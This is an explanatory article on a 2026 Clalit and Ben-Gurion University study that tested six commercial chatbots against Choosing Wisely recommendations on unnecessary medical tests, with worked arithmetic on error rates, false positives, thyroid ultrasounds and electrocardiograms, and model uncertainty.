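# Can chatbots recognise unnecessary medical tests? The 2026 Clalit and Ben-Gurion University study

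## Why an extra medical test can do harm

Low-value care is a test or treatment whose likely benefit to a particular patient is too small to justify its harms and its cost. Doctors have campaigned against it for more than a decade. Many people now ask chatbots medical questions, and the chatbots might recommend unneeded care as freely as humans do. In October 2026, a team led by Dean Ariel, a family doctor at the Israeli health organisation Clalit Health Services, and Guy Laban of Ben-Gurion University of the Negev published a study of six commercial AI models in the journal *Annals of Internal Medicine*. It tested whether the models could recognise when a patient needs a test or treatment and when the patient is better off without one.

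A patient can be better off without a test. In *שואלים את הצ'אט אם להיבדק?*, a Hebrew news report on the study (Guetta, 2026), Ariel says that overuse comes from anxious patients who ask for tests and from clinicians who order them out of uncertainty, fear of missing something, or pressure. Some of these tests can injure people directly. Ariel gives the example of a patient who has had stomach pain for two weeks and wants a colonoscopy without a medical reason. The examination is invasive, requires anaesthesia and can damage the bowel.

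### What follows an unneeded test

An MRI scan of the back carries little of that direct risk, and the harm usually comes from what the scan shows. In *AI chatbots can identify unnecessary medical tests*, Ariel told Swan (2026) that an unneeded MRI often shows a bulging disc that causes no symptoms, and that finding it leads to worry and unnecessary treatment. The bulge is real, but once it is in the report, a patient with a sore back may blame it for the pain, and the doctor may follow it up with a specialist's appointment or a second scan.

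Doctors call such a discovery an incidental finding, meaning that it is unrelated to the reason for the test. (The disc is an imperfect example, since a doctor who scans a sore back is already looking at the back.) The chain of further tests, worry and treatment that can follow is a care cascade. *Cascades of Care After Incidental Findings in a US National Survey* (Ganguli, Simpkin and colleagues, 2019) reports 376 usable replies from American internists, who are specialists in general adult medicine, about their experience of cascades. Of these respondents, 99.4% had seen a cascade and 86.7% said cascades had harmed their patients, most often through psychological distress, the burden of treatment or the expense; 15.6% reported physical harm. A third thought that the test that began their most recent cascade might not have been appropriate.

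These figures come from doctors' recollections in a survey with a 44.7% response rate, and they don't measure what share of scans start a cascade. Of the doctors who responded, 90.9% had seen a cascade uncover something important that they could act on, and 59.0% had seen one uncover a cancer. But fruitless cascades were more frequent. 31.1% of doctors saw them at least monthly, compared with 14.8% for useful ones.

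Experience does not reliably teach doctors to order fewer tests. In the same survey, a third of the doctors said that a cascade with a useful discovery had made them more likely to order the initial test again, and about as many said that a fruitless one had made them less likely to. Some apparent successes are also illusory. *האנשים שנעשו חולים בלי שקרה להם דבר* (Ariel, 2026), a Hebrew newspaper column about healthy people whom tests turn into patients, discusses such cases. Pathologists find thyroid cancer in a considerable share of people who died of unrelated causes, about a third in some studies. These tumours never caused any trouble, but if an ultrasound had found them earlier, the people who had them would have become cancer patients and later cancer survivors. Finding many such tumours improves survival figures even if nobody lives longer.

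### The same test in two patients

Tests also raise many false alarms in healthy people. Ariel attributes this to arithmetic rather than faulty equipment, because the value of a positive result depends on how common the disease is among the people tested.

Suppose 10,000 people without any warning signs take a test for a disease that 0.5% of them have. The test has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning it comes back positive for 90% of people who have the disease, and a specificity of 90%, meaning it comes back negative for 90% of people who don't. It detects the disease in 45 of the 50 people who have it, but also gives a positive result to 995 of the 9,950 who don't. Of the 1,040 people who test positive, only 45, or about 4%, have the disease.

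In another group of 10,000 people, everyone has a warning sign that raises their chance of disease to 20% before testing. The test performs as before.

| | No warning sign | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of disease before the test | 0.5% | 20% |
| People with the disease | 50 | 2,000 |
| True positive results | 45 | 1,800 |
| False positive results | 995 | 800 |
| Cases the test misses | 5 | 200 |
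| Chance of disease after a positive result | 4.3% | 69.2% |
| Chance of disease after a negative result | 0.06% | 2.7% |

In the table, a positive result multiplies the odds of disease by nine, because sick people are nine times as likely as healthy people to get one (90% against 10%). Odds of 1 to 199 become 9 to 199, so the disease is still unlikely. Odds of 1 to 4 become 9 to 4, so the disease is now more likely than not. A negative result divides the odds by nine, but people without the warning sign gain little from this because they were almost certainly well already.

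In the first group, about 23 people face follow-up for each one who is ill. Ariel recounts that Mercer Rang, a Canadian orthopaedic surgeon, called what happens to the other 22 "Ulysses syndrome" in 1972. A healthy person sets out on a long journey because of one odd value in a routine blood test and ends up back where they started, healthy.

Whether 23 follow-ups per case is too many depends on the disease and on the follow-up. That number may be acceptable if the disease is deadly and curable and the next step is a second blood sample, but probably not if the next step is surgery. It therefore makes little sense to call a test wasteful without saying for whom, which makes low-value care hard to count. *Choosing Wisely Campaign*, a review focused on heart medicine, describes an attempt to count it using the bills of patients in Medicare, the American public insurance scheme mainly for older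 people. The researchers checked 26 services and found that about 42% of patients had received at least one low-value service under broad criteria, and 25% under stricter criteria.

### Choosing Wisely

Choosing Wisely, the best-known effort to turn this reasoning into usable advice, is a campaign in which medical societies list tests and treatments that doctors and patients should question. The foundation of the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) launched it in 2012. According to the ABIM Foundation's *Choosing Wisely* page, nine societies supplied the first 45 examples, and by 2023 more than 80 societies had contributed over 700 recommendations. The foundation no longer maintains the American lists and encourages the societies to publish their own, but the idea has lasted elsewhere. Blizovsky (2026), in *מודלי שפה ממליצים רק לעתים רחוקות על בדיקות מיותרות*, a Hebrew report on the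 Clalit study, reports that the campaign operates in more than 30 countries, including Israel, and that Ariel and Laban's team built their test from 15 of its recommendations.

Each society writes its own list. Daniel Wolfson of the ABIM Foundation told Healio, in *Low-value services within Choosing Wisely often revenue neutral for recommending societies* (2022), that societies were asked to pick things that doctors do often or that cost patients a lot, that the society's own members control, and for which there is good evidence of overuse. He gave scans for low back pain as one example. Methods differ by country. The Dutch association of internists emailed all its members for proposals, according to *Patient education materials to implement choosing wisely recommendations for internal medicine* (Laan, Huiszoon and colleagues, 2021). *Implementing a Multifaceted Intervention among Internal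 Medicine Residents* reports that a committee of six hospital doctors drew up the Swiss hospital list, weighing evidence, frequency, savings, and risks and benefits to patients. *Highlighting the need for de-implementation* describes a more systematic method in Finland, where guideline writers derived recommendations from existing clinical guidelines.

The results are mostly one-line prohibitions. Zadro, Farey and colleagues (2019), in *Do choosing wisely recommendations about low-value care target income-generating treatments*, collected 1,293 recommendations from eight countries and found that 93.6% advised against something. Many leave room for judgement, with 41.9% containing a qualifier such as "don't routinely" or "unless necessary". Given the arithmetic above, some qualifiers are hard to avoid, because a patient with the warning sign is a real exception. Zadro and colleagues would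 still like fewer, since doctors can interpret "routinely" in a way that lets them carry on as before.

Publishing a list of recommendations does little by itself. *The Impact of Choosing Wisely Interventions on Low-Value Medical Services* (Cliff, Avanceña and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 131 articles from the United States. Efforts that only sent the recommendations to doctors and the public produced the intended result 13% of the time, compared with 65% for those that actively tried to change practice. Programmes with several components succeeded more often than those with one (77% against 47%). Only 17% of the studies had a control group, so I trust the ranking more than the percentages.

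An example from children's medicine shows why studies of campaigns against unnecessary tests need control groups. *Choosing Wisely in pediatric healthcare*, a narrative review, cites a study of 36 American children's hospitals in which chest X-rays for bronchiolitis, a common lung infection in infants, fell by 31.5% between 2008 and 2017. The Choosing Wisely recommendation against these X-rays came out in 2013, but the decline was steady across the whole period, so the campaign is unlikely to have caused all of it.

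Better evidence comes from a randomised trial at eight primary care clinics, *Using Behavioral Economics to Reduce Low-Value Care Among Older Adults*, in which the researchers invited clinicians to commit in writing to following certain recommendations for older patients. The odds that a patient received one of the low-value services fell by 21%, a real but modest effect. Leaflets for patients did not change practice in the two Dutch emergency departments that Laan and colleagues studied. However, only 19% of patients had received the leaflet, and unneeded care was already rare for two of the three recommendations, so the trial provides little evidence about what a leaflet could do if people read it.

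### Whose income the lists spare

A society that writes its own list can leave out whatever its members earn money from. To measure this, Zadro and colleagues took the 552 recommendations that advised against treatments and could be matched to one profession, and identified those about a scheduled procedure with its own fee, such as an operation. These made up 15.6% of the recommendations about treatments that a society's own members provide, compared with 40.4% of those about treatments that others provide.

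The gap is large, but the paper overstates it. By its own counts, 79 of the 98 recommendations on income-generating treatments target members, yet it concludes that most target non-members. Societies rarely comment on other professions' treatments (47 recommendations out of 552), and when they do, they target lucrative ones. Surgical societies were, perhaps surprisingly, the exception, as 45.5% of their treatment recommendations concerned paid procedures, against 12.9% for medical societies. Even so, the eight societies that include orthopaedic surgeons had produced just nine recommendations about low-value surgery, while 23 societies of various kinds had warned against scans for back pain.

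Zadro and colleagues left diagnostic tests out of the comparison, although tests make up nearly half of the lists. A later analysis of 626 American recommendations included them. Ishani Ganguli, who also led the survey on cascades, told Healio that 64.2% of the services would make little difference to the income of the society's members, while 33.4% brought them revenue. So in about a third of the recommendations, societies did ask their members to give up some income. Radiologists, for instance, proposed limits on scans they perform themselves, and a newspaper editorial quoted in *#RSNA14*, a 2014 conference report, praised them for it. Wolfson responded to the criticism by saying that the foundation had asked societies to put patient safety first and disregard revenue.

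I find the criticism persuasive about what the lists leave out, but much less so about what they include. A society's advice on back scans can be right even if the society is reluctant to mention its own operations. If an AI system is tested against the lists, a good score therefore shows restraint only on the topics that societies were willing to name, which include few expensive operations.

### What a language model could have learned

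A chatbot is a product built on a language model, an AI system that is trained on large amounts of text and answers questions in words. Medical writing includes the Choosing Wisely lists and a large literature on overuse, but also many descriptions of doctors ordering one more test. A model trained on it could plausibly have learnt either to avoid unnecessary tests or to recommend too many. Ariel made the same point to Swan, saying that the models had learnt from human clinical literature, "including our less disciplined habits".

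Clalit had its own reasons to care about the answer. It is the largest healthcare provider in Israel, with seven main hospitals and more than 4.5 million members (Leventer-Roberts, Lev Bar-Or and colleagues, 2021, *Choosing Wisely*). *Choosing Wisely* used ten years of Clalit's records to study two kinds of unjustified imaging. Clalit is also a health fund, so it covers its members' care as well as providing much of it. It mostly has to pay for an unneeded MRI, whereas a clinic that charges by the scan earns money from one.

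## How the study tested six language models, and its overall result

Guetta reports that Ariel and Laban, a senior member of Ben-Gurion University's engineering faculty, ran the study with Stav Andelman of Rabin Medical Center. The team wrote 225 scenarios from its 15 Choosing Wisely recommendations, an average of 15 for each. Each scenario briefly described an invented patient, and some concerned treatments rather than tests. Six commercial language models answered questions about these patients, and the researchers compared thousands of responses with reference answers, which followed from the recommendations and which the study counted as correct.

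A model could make two kinds of mistake. Over-recommendation means advising a test or treatment when the reference answer is to do nothing, and under-recommendation means advising against one when the reference answer is to go ahead.

### One patient in two versions

To catch both mistakes, the researchers wrote scenarios in which the patient needs no intervention and parallel scenarios with added details that justify one, according to Blizovsky. Back pain shows how such a pair works. The Hospitalist, a magazine for American hospital doctors, lists a Choosing Wisely recommendation against scans in the early weeks of low back pain unless the patient has "red flags", or signs of something serious. The following pair of scenarios is an invented example, not one from the study.

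A 42-year-old woman has had lower back pain for ten days, since carrying boxes during a house move. She has no fever and has never had cancer. Her legs are strong, she has normal feeling everywhere and she has no trouble passing urine. The question is whether she should have an MRI scan of her back now, and the reference answer is no.

In the matching version she is the same age, with the same pain and the same boxes, but since yesterday she has been numb between her legs and unable to empty her bladder. Something may be pressing on the nerves at the base of her spine, and without quick surgery she could permanently lose control of her bladder. This time the reference answer is that she should have an urgent MRI scan of her back.

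A model that always answered "no" would get a perfect score on the first version of every such pair. A study that used only those versions would not reveal that the same model would send the woman with the numbness home. Always answering "yes" would catch every emergency, but it would also mean scanning every patient with a sore back. To do well on both versions, a model must change its answer when the medical facts change.

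The same problem arises whenever one answer is much more common than the other. McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*, give the example of a condition that appears in 5% of medical notes. A model that always answers "negative" is right 95% of the time but misses every case. One remedy is balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on notes with the condition and its accuracy on notes without it. This model scores 0% on the first and 100% on the second, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, no better than a coin toss.

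The study reports separate error rates for scenarios that called for action and those that did not. A single overall accuracy figure would depend on the mix of the two, and it is not established how many of the 225 scenarios called for action.

Paired scenarios can also mislead, because a model could get both answers right in the invented example merely by reacting to alarming words such as "numb" and "bladder". A harder version would mention numbness in one foot that the woman has had for twenty years, or a fever that went away a month before the pain began. McKinney and colleagues advise testing models on patients with ambiguous symptoms as well as textbook cases, because doctors see many such patients in ordinary practice. A test with only clear-cut pairs would make models look better than they would be in a clinic.

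### Details that affect the error rates

Several details of the procedure that can each affect an error rate are not established: which six models and versions the team used, how it worded the questions, whether a patient or a doctor appeared to be asking, how often it repeated each question, and how it scored the answers.

The choice of models matters because companies keep replacing them. *Measuring Consistency Between Large Language Models' Responses to Preventive Care Queries* (Johnson and Gaissmaier, 2026) compared chatbot answers with the official American recommendations on preventive care, and found that newer models agreed with the recommendations markedly more often. If the Israeli team used older versions, the error rates it found may be higher than those of today's chatbots. Laban also told Swan that different chatbots could give sharply conflicting advice on identical cases,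 so the average is a poor guide to any one product.

The wording of a question also matters. "Should this patient have an MRI scan?" is a closed question about one named test, with a yes or no answer. If the question is open-ended, such as "What should we do about this patient's back pain?", the model has to propose any tests itself. A model can do well on the closed question and still suggest a scan that nobody has mentioned. Who is asking may also make a difference, because doctors tend to supply the findings that rule out danger, while patients may not know which ones matter. Johnson and Gaissmaier found that particular ways of prompting brought the models' answers closer to the official advice.

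Six models and 225 scenarios make 1,350 combinations, and Swan reports thousands of responses, so the team must have repeated or reworded the question for at least some of them. Repeats are useful because a language model can give different answers to the same question. If a model wrongly recommends a scan one time in five, researchers who ask only once have an 80% chance of missing the error.

But ten answers about the woman with back pain show how consistent a model is about her case, and very little about how it would handle other patients. The thousands of responses cover only 225 invented patients and 15 recommendations, so a margin of error that treated each response as a separate case would be too narrow.

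How the researchers count vague answers could matter more than any of this. Johnson and Gaissmaier found that models departed from the official advice on preventive care mainly because they avoided definite statements. Suppose a model gives 100 answers about patients who don't need a test. It recommends a test in five, advises against it in 85, and suggests talking to a doctor in ten. The over-recommendation rate is 5% if those ten count as restraint, 15% if they count as failures, and 5.6% if the researchers drop them.

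Swan gives 94.6% as the share of unneeded care that the models in the Israeli study rightly advised against. That figure and the 5.4% who got the wrong advice add up to exactly 100%, which leaves no third category for vague answers. Either the questions forced a yes or a no, or the researchers counted vague answers as right or wrong, or left them out. A forced choice makes answers easier to score, but chatbots in ordinary use can hedge, and an anxious patient may well take "you could consider a scan" as a yes.

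### How firm the reference answers are

The reference answers come from Choosing Wisely recommendations, which The Hospitalist describes as "not guidelines or mandates". The recommendations identify care that is often unnecessary and are meant to start a conversation between doctor and patient. To use them to mark answers right or wrong, a researcher has to describe the patient fully enough to rule out any reasonable exception.

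This is hard to do 225 times. If one in twenty of the scenarios that call for no action described a patient for whom a sensible doctor might act, a model that acted in exactly those cases would have an over-recommendation rate of 5% without giving any bad advice. The rate the study found was only slightly higher. A panel of outside doctors who answered the scenarios independently could show how many were open to dispute, but it is unclear whether the team used one.

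The models' training text may also have included the answers. McKinney and colleagues warn about this overlap between test material and training text, which is called contamination. The team wrote its own scenarios, but the recommendations behind them have been public for years and were very probably in the training text. This isn't a flaw for someone who wants sound advice about a sore back, since knowledge of the recommendations would improve a doctor's advice too. But it is one more reason not to extend the result to care that no medical society has listed.

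### What the two error rates imply

The models recommended an intervention in 5.4% of the cases where the right course was to do nothing, and advised against an intervention in 0.6% of the cases where the patient needed one. Their balanced accuracy was therefore 97.0%, and a model that ignored the patient's details could not have come close to that. Whatever its other limits, the study is good evidence that the models could tell apart the two kinds of patient it described.

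Both rates are averages over very different topics, and over-recommendation was far more common for electrocardiograms and thyroid ultrasounds than for the rest. The models missed little, and the 0.6% rate reflects too few errors to show what sort of patient they tend to miss. If about half of the scenarios called for action, a single scenario that every model failed every time would by itself have produced a rate of 0.9%.

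Swan gives no matching figure for doctors, so it is unclear whether 5.4% is better or worse than their rate. *SycoEval-EM* (2026), a study of language models in simulated emergency visits, includes an estimate that low-value care makes up 10–30% of health spending. That share of spending can't be compared with the 5.4%, which is a share of answers about patients who need nothing.

The 5.4% is the share of questions calling for no intervention where the models advised one anyway, not the share of advised interventions that are unneeded. The second share depends on how many of the people who ask need an intervention, just as the chance that a positive test result is correct depends on how common the disease is. If people asked 1,000 questions, of which 800 called for no intervention and 200 called for one, models with the study's error rates would advise about 43 unneeded interventions (5.4%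 of 800) and miss about one needed intervention (0.6% of 200). They would also advise the other 199 needed interventions, so roughly 18% of the 242 they advised would be unneeded.

If 500 of 1,000 questions call for action, the models' recommendations would include 497 needed interventions and 27 unneeded ones, so about 5% would be unneeded. If only 50 of the questions call for action, about half of the recommendations would be unneeded.

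| Questions that call for action, out of 1,000 | 50 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unneeded interventions advised | 51 | 43 | 27 |
| Needed interventions advised | 50 | 199 | 497 |
| Needed interventions missed | 0.3 | 1.2 | 3 |
| Share of advised interventions that are unneeded | 51% | 18% | 5% |
| Share of "no" answers that are wrong | 0.03% | 0.16% | 0.6% |

In every column, the chatbot's advice is more reliable when it says not to act than when it says to act. When 200 of the questions call for action, about one in 630 "no" answers is wrong, compared with about one in six "yes" answers. Patients therefore have more reason to ask a doctor for a second opinion when the chatbot recommends a test than when it reassures them, at least if they have described their symptoms as fully as the scenarios did.

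The column closest to real life depends on who is using the chatbot. The study can't show which column that is, because the researchers chose the mix of scenarios. A chatbot used mostly by healthy people who want a scan for reassurance would be near the left of the table. One that a specialist clinic uses for patients already referred by other doctors would be further to the right. People who ask mainly about the topics where the models do badly will also get much worse advice than the average suggests.

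### Weighing a missed illness against an unneeded test

The 44 mistakes, 43 unneeded interventions and one missed intervention, are not equally serious. In the invented example, an unneeded MRI scan might take up the woman's afternoon and cause her some worry, or start her on a care cascade, while missing a needed scan could leave her incontinent for life.

If 200 questions in 1,000 call for action, the models recommend 43.2 unneeded interventions and miss 1.2 needed ones, a ratio of 36 to 1. The two kinds of error then do equal total harm if a miss is 36 times as harmful as an unneeded intervention. If a miss does less harm than that, most of the damage comes from over-recommendation, even though each case is milder. The break-even ratio is 9 when 500 of the 1,000 questions call for action and 171 when 50 do.

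How much worse it is to miss a needed test or treatment than to give an unnecessary one varies across medicine. For the woman with back pain, a miss is probably hundreds of times worse than an extra scan. But when a procedure is invasive and the condition usually clears up by itself, an unnecessary procedure may be worse than a miss, since it can do more damage than the delay. The study's rates combine tests with treatments, so they group together errors that differ greatly in harm.

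The ratio also determines how sure a doctor or a model should be before acting. Let *p* be the chance that the patient needs the intervention, and let a miss be *k* times as harmful as an unneeded intervention. Holding back costs *k* with probability *p*, and going ahead costs 1 with probability 1 − *p*. Going ahead is better when *kp* is larger than 1 − *p*, which is to say when

*p* > 1 / (1 + *k*).

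If missing a needed intervention is as bad as giving an unneeded one, intervening is worthwhile once the chance of need exceeds 50%. The threshold drops to 10% if a miss is nine times worse, and to 1% if it is 99 times worse. A doctor who scans 100 people to find one who needed the scan may therefore be right to do so.

A model that is cautious in the usual medical sense, ordering one more test to be safe, behaves as if its threshold were low. It misses fewer ill people and sends more healthy ones for tests. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company made a model more cautious, halving its under-recommendation rate to 0.3% and doubling its over-recommendation rate to 10.8%. If 200 of every 1,000 questions called for action, the model would catch 0.6 more patients who need something and advise 43 more unneeded interventions. That is 72 unneeded interventions for each additional patient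 caught, so the change would do more good than harm only if missing a patient were more than 72 times as bad as advising an unneeded intervention.

As a model catches more patients, each additional one usually comes with more unneeded interventions. A model that recommended everything to everyone would miss nobody, but compared with the six models in the study, it would advise about 630 more unneeded interventions for each additional patient it caught. McKinney and colleagues describe decision curve analysis, which makes this comparison systematically. It calculates the net benefit of following a model at a range of thresholds and compares it with the benefit of treating every patient or none. The study's two overall rates show only the models' average performance, so they can't show how many more patients a different threshold would catch.

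The over-recommendation rate was nine times the under-recommendation rate, which might suggest that the models lean towards action. One possible reason is that the harms of unnecessary imaging are uncertain, spread out and slow to appear, and *SycoEval-EM* points out that human clinicians give too little weight to such harms. A missed emergency has an identifiable victim, while the harm from an extra scan falls partly on people who never appear in the conversation. Ariel told Guetta that all overuse displaces good medicine that doctors could have practised.

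The same gap could come from the way the researchers built the scenarios. They added details to justify an intervention, and a detail that is strong enough to settle the reference answer, like the numbness in the invented example, may also be hard to miss. When the patient needs nothing, there is no such detail, and the model has to recognise that nothing in the description justifies the test. If that is harder, even a model with no bias for or against intervention would make more errors on these cases. Having doctors answer the same scenarios without seeing the reference answers could help separate the two explanations by showing whether people also find these cases harder.

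## Errors where doctors disagree, and what "human-like uncertainty" means

An average error rate of 5.4% could mean that the models were slightly unreliable about everything or very unreliable about a few things. The results by topic point to a few things. According to Swan, the models recommended an unneeded electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, in 28.3% of responses about low-risk patients. They recommended an unneeded thyroid ultrasound in 42.8% of cases where the patient had a small nodule that had turned up by chance. (The thyroid is a gland at the front of the neck, and a nodule is a lump in it.)

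Thyroid ultrasounds and electrocardiograms could account for about 88% of the over-recommendation. If each of the 15 topics supplied the same number of responses about patients who needed nothing, the 15 error rates would add up to 81 percentage points (15 × 5.4). These two topics make up 71.1 of those points, which leaves 9.9 for the other 13.

| Topic | Over-recommendation rate | Contribution to the 5.4% average | Share of these errors |
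|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid ultrasound | 42.8% | 2.85 points | 53% |
| Electrocardiogram | 28.3% | 1.89 points | 35% |
| The other 13 topics | 0.8% on average | 0.66 points | 12% |

*AI Models Curb Low-Value Care Lapses* (Yesil, 2026), a short commentary on the study, also names thyroid ultrasound as the main source of the errors. But the equal weighting is an assumption. If the two topics with high error rates each supplied half as many responses as each of the others, they would account for just under half of the errors, and the other topics would average about 3%. The two topics can't have supplied much more than an equal share of responses, because their errors alone would then have pushed the overall average above 5.4%.

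### The spread between chatbots

Laban described conflicting advice to Swan, with rates of unnecessary recommendations ranging from below 10% to 80%. It is unclear which cases he meant, but the range must describe only part of the test. If one of the six models had an 80% rate across every scenario that called for no action and the other five never made a mistake, the average would still be 13.3%, far above 5.4%.

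The same reasoning rules out most single topics. If one model reached 80% on a topic, the average for that topic must be at least 13.3%, but under equal weighting the averages for the 13 better topics add up to only 9.9 points. Laban was therefore probably talking about thyroid ultrasounds, electrocardiograms or both, unless he meant a few individual scenarios.

The study's average of 42.8% for recommending a thyroid ultrasound could come from very different behaviour. All six models might have recommended it 42.8% of the time, or three might have recommended it 80% of the time and the other three 5.6%. If the models are split as in the second case, a patient's advice depends mostly on which chatbot they use. Laban's range suggests something closer to a split, although the rates of the models between the highest and lowest are unknown.

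Patients cannot easily find out which sort of chatbot they are using. Basu (2026) describes a proposal for "Values In the Model" labels, which would disclose the clinical values behind an AI system's recommendations. He points out that nobody has the data to fill them in. Each chatbot's rate of unneeded ultrasounds would be a useful entry on such a label.

### Electrocardiograms in people who feel well

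An electrocardiogram takes a few minutes, costs little and doesn't hurt. Doctors agree on its use for a patient with chest pain but disagree about its use in healthy people. The American family doctors' Choosing Wisely list advises against yearly electrocardiograms, or any other heart screening, for low-risk patients without symptoms. By 2014, six American specialty societies had put heart tests for low-risk patients on their lists. The recording can look normal in someone with narrowed arteries and abnormal in someone with a healthy heart, and an abnormal result may lead to an exercise test or a catheter in the arteries.

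Official recommendations on electrocardiograms differ somewhat. In 2018 the US Preventive Services Task Force, which issues the official American advice on preventive care, recommended against using them to screen low-risk adults and found too little evidence to judge for people at higher risk. In 2010 the two main American cardiology societies had advised that doctors could consider an electrocardiogram even for adults without symptoms, high blood pressure or diabetes. European cardiologists recommend electrocardiograms for young competitive athletes, but American cardiologists have declined to recommend them for all such athletes.

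For ordinary healthy adults, though, most written advice agrees, while what doctors do varies widely. Sacha Bhatia and colleagues reported in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2017 that 21.5% of low-risk adults in Ontario had an electrocardiogram within 30 days of a yearly check-up. The share ranged from 1.8% to 76.1% across family practices.

The models' rate of 28.3% is not far from the Ontario average, and the spread from below 10% to 80% is similar to the variation among Ontario practices. The comparison is loose because the models answered questions about invented patients, while some of the Canadian patients may have had good reasons for the test that were missing from their records.

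The habit may survive partly because an individual doctor rarely sees the harm. Another Ontario study, summarised in the research digest NEJM Journal Watch, followed low-risk patients after unneeded screening tests at yearly check-ups. Within 90 days, every 100 patients who had a chest X-ray had about two more CT scans and 0.9 more consultations with a lung specialist than 100 similar patients who had no X-ray. A doctor could order dozens of these X-rays without noticing any consequence.

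### Small thyroid nodules

The thyroid dispute is different because the guidelines conflict. The recommendation the Israeli team used is not confirmed, and several would fit the words "unneeded thyroid ultrasound". American endocrinologists, who treat hormone disorders, advise against routinely scanning patients who have abnormal thyroid blood tests but no lump that a doctor can feel. *Choosing Wisely for Thyroid Conditions* (Dora, Biscolla and colleagues, 2021) describes a Brazilian proposal against using ultrasound to look for nodules in people whose neck seems normal on examination. Neither recommendation covers patients whose nodule has already been found.

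The American College of Radiology's Choosing Wisely list advises against an ultrasound for a thyroid nodule found by chance on another scan in a low-risk patient, unless the nodule reaches a size limit that depends on age. The limit is 1 cm for people under 35 and 1.5 cm for everyone else. Swan's description of small, incidentally discovered nodules matches this recommendation much better than it matches the others.

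Suppose a healthy 50-year-old has a CT scan after a car accident, and it happens to show an 8 mm thyroid nodule. Radiologists would leave the nodule alone, but thyroid specialists would examine it with ultrasound. The American Thyroid Association's 2015 guidelines recommend an ultrasound for every patient with a known or suspected nodule, including one found by chance on another scan. If the study used a case like this, a model's answer could have been marked wrong even though it followed those guidelines.

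Each side has an argument. An ultrasound shows features that a CT scan can't, including some associated with a higher risk of cancer. But the same 2015 guidelines generally advise against taking a tissue sample from a nodule smaller than 1 cm, so a worrying result would mostly lead to more ultrasounds. And since many people die with small thyroid cancers that never harmed them, finding one early may not help.

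Specialists can also rank the same advice differently, as they did with the Brazilian proposal. A task force of 14 thyroid specialists gave it 9.1 out of 10, the joint second-highest score among 35 candidates. The society then asked all its members to score the top ten, and the 683 who responded didn't score the proposal highly enough for the final list of five. They preferred other items but weren't necessarily against it, since even the lowest-scoring of the ten got 7.6.

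Doctors' record with thyroid ultrasound is hard to compare with the models'. Applied Radiology's *Study Finds 1 in 13 Thyroid Ultrasounds Unnecessary, Raising Overdiagnosis Concerns* describes an analysis of more than 11,000 adults at four sites of the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group. About 7.6% of first thyroid ultrasounds were inappropriate under established guidelines. That figure is a share of the scans doctors performed, while the models' 42.8% is a share of the patients who didn't need one, so the lower percentage doesn't show that doctors did better.

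Converting one into the other requires knowing how many patients went without a scan. Suppose doctors performed 10,000 ultrasounds, of which 760 were unneeded. If another 240 patients didn't need a scan and didn't get one, the doctors over-ordered in 76% of the cases where a scan was unneeded. If there were 9,240 such patients instead of 240, the rate was 7.6%. The choice of guideline also matters, because a scan of the 8 mm nodule is appropriate under the thyroid specialists' rule but inappropriate under the radiologists'.

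Even a small share of unneeded scans is expensive nationally. *Evaluating the Total Healthcare Cost of Inappropriately Ordered Thyroid Ultrasounds* (Toro-Tobon, Thao and colleagues, 2025) cites a projection that overuse of thyroid ultrasound will help raise American healthcare costs from $1.5 billion to $3.5 billion by 2030.

### Four meanings of uncertainty

The headline of Swan's article attributes human "uncertainty" to chatbots, and Ariel described the models as "stumbling primarily where we doctors ourselves hesitate". But hesitation differs from disagreement, since a single doctor can hesitate and a group of doctors can disagree even when each of them is sure. For language models, "uncertainty" could refer to at least four patterns, each of which needs to be measured separately.

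| Meaning | How to measure it | Status in the Israeli study |
|---|---|---|
| A model changes its answer when someone repeats the question | Ask many times and count the reversals | No known result |
| Models contradict each other | Compare their answers about identical patients | Measured, with rates from below 10% to 80% |
| Errors cluster where doctors differ | Compare error rates by topic with a measure of doctors' disagreement | Error rates measured; unclear how the team judged disagreement |
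| A model says that it is unsure | Record its stated confidence and check it against its accuracy | No known result |

The claim about "human-like uncertainty" is therefore based on the clustering of errors, and the spread between models is a separate finding. Neither shows that any single model was uncertain. A model that recommends an ultrasound in 80% of responses might give different answers for the same patient on repeated attempts, or it might always recommend the scan for four patients in five and never for the fifth.

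Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, directly tested whether models vary their answers when doctors disagree. Several of the researchers work at Clalit's research institute. They wrote 50 dilemmas, each with two defensible answers, such as whether to keep a psychiatric patient in hospital by force. Twenty-five American physicians answered each dilemma once, and 12 models answered each one ten times.

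The researchers measured how divided each set of answers was by its entropy. If a share *p* of the answers favours one option, the entropy is

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*),

which is 0 when all the answers agree and 1 when they split evenly. The physicians' median was 0.855, which is what a split of 18 to 7 produces. For 11 of the 12 models the median was zero, so on at least half of the dilemmas each of those models made the same choice all ten times.

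The models did not waver more on the dilemmas that divided the physicians. The correlation between the two kinds of entropy averaged −0.005 across the models and never exceeded 0.29. The models also stayed consistent when the wording changed. When the researchers paraphrased the key sentences, the models reversed their choice less than 9% of the time, compared with 3% when nothing changed and 23% when the ethical content was turned around.

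The study compared ten answers from one model with single answers from 25 people, so it can't rule out that a physician who faced the same dilemma ten times would be just as consistent. Its dilemmas also concern conflicts of values, which may work differently from a question about a nodule. Still, the result is strong evidence that disagreement among doctors doesn't necessarily make a model indecisive.

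The models did differ from one another about as much as the physicians did. Chandak and colleagues used the choices to estimate how much weight each model and each physician gave to the patient's wishes, the patient's benefit, the avoidance of harm and fairness. The average distance between two models' priorities was 0.100 on their scale, against 0.114 between two physicians, a difference that could easily be chance. Eight of the 12 models fell within the range of the individual physicians. The other four gave the patient's wishes between 6.1% and 12.8% of the total weight, compared with 43.7% for the physicians as a group.

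This suggests one way chatbots could come to differ so much over a thyroid nodule. Two models may be trained on the same facts about small thyroid cancers and still balance the risk of a missed cancer against that of an unneeded biopsy differently. Each would then repeat its own answer confidently. A patient would learn very little by asking the same chatbot again, but asking a different one might show that the question is unsettled.

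The wording of an answer is a poor guide to uncertainty. Chandak and colleagues found that the models' explanations usually mentioned considerations on both sides before making the same choice as always. Johnson and Gaissmaier give an example of hedging where the official advice is fairly firm. The Preventive Services Task Force supports counselling to encourage breastfeeding because it found, with reasonable certainty, a moderate benefit. The model also supported counselling, but added that the decision depended on the patient's goals and her doctor's opinion, so the researchers' rating system classed the answer as equivocal.

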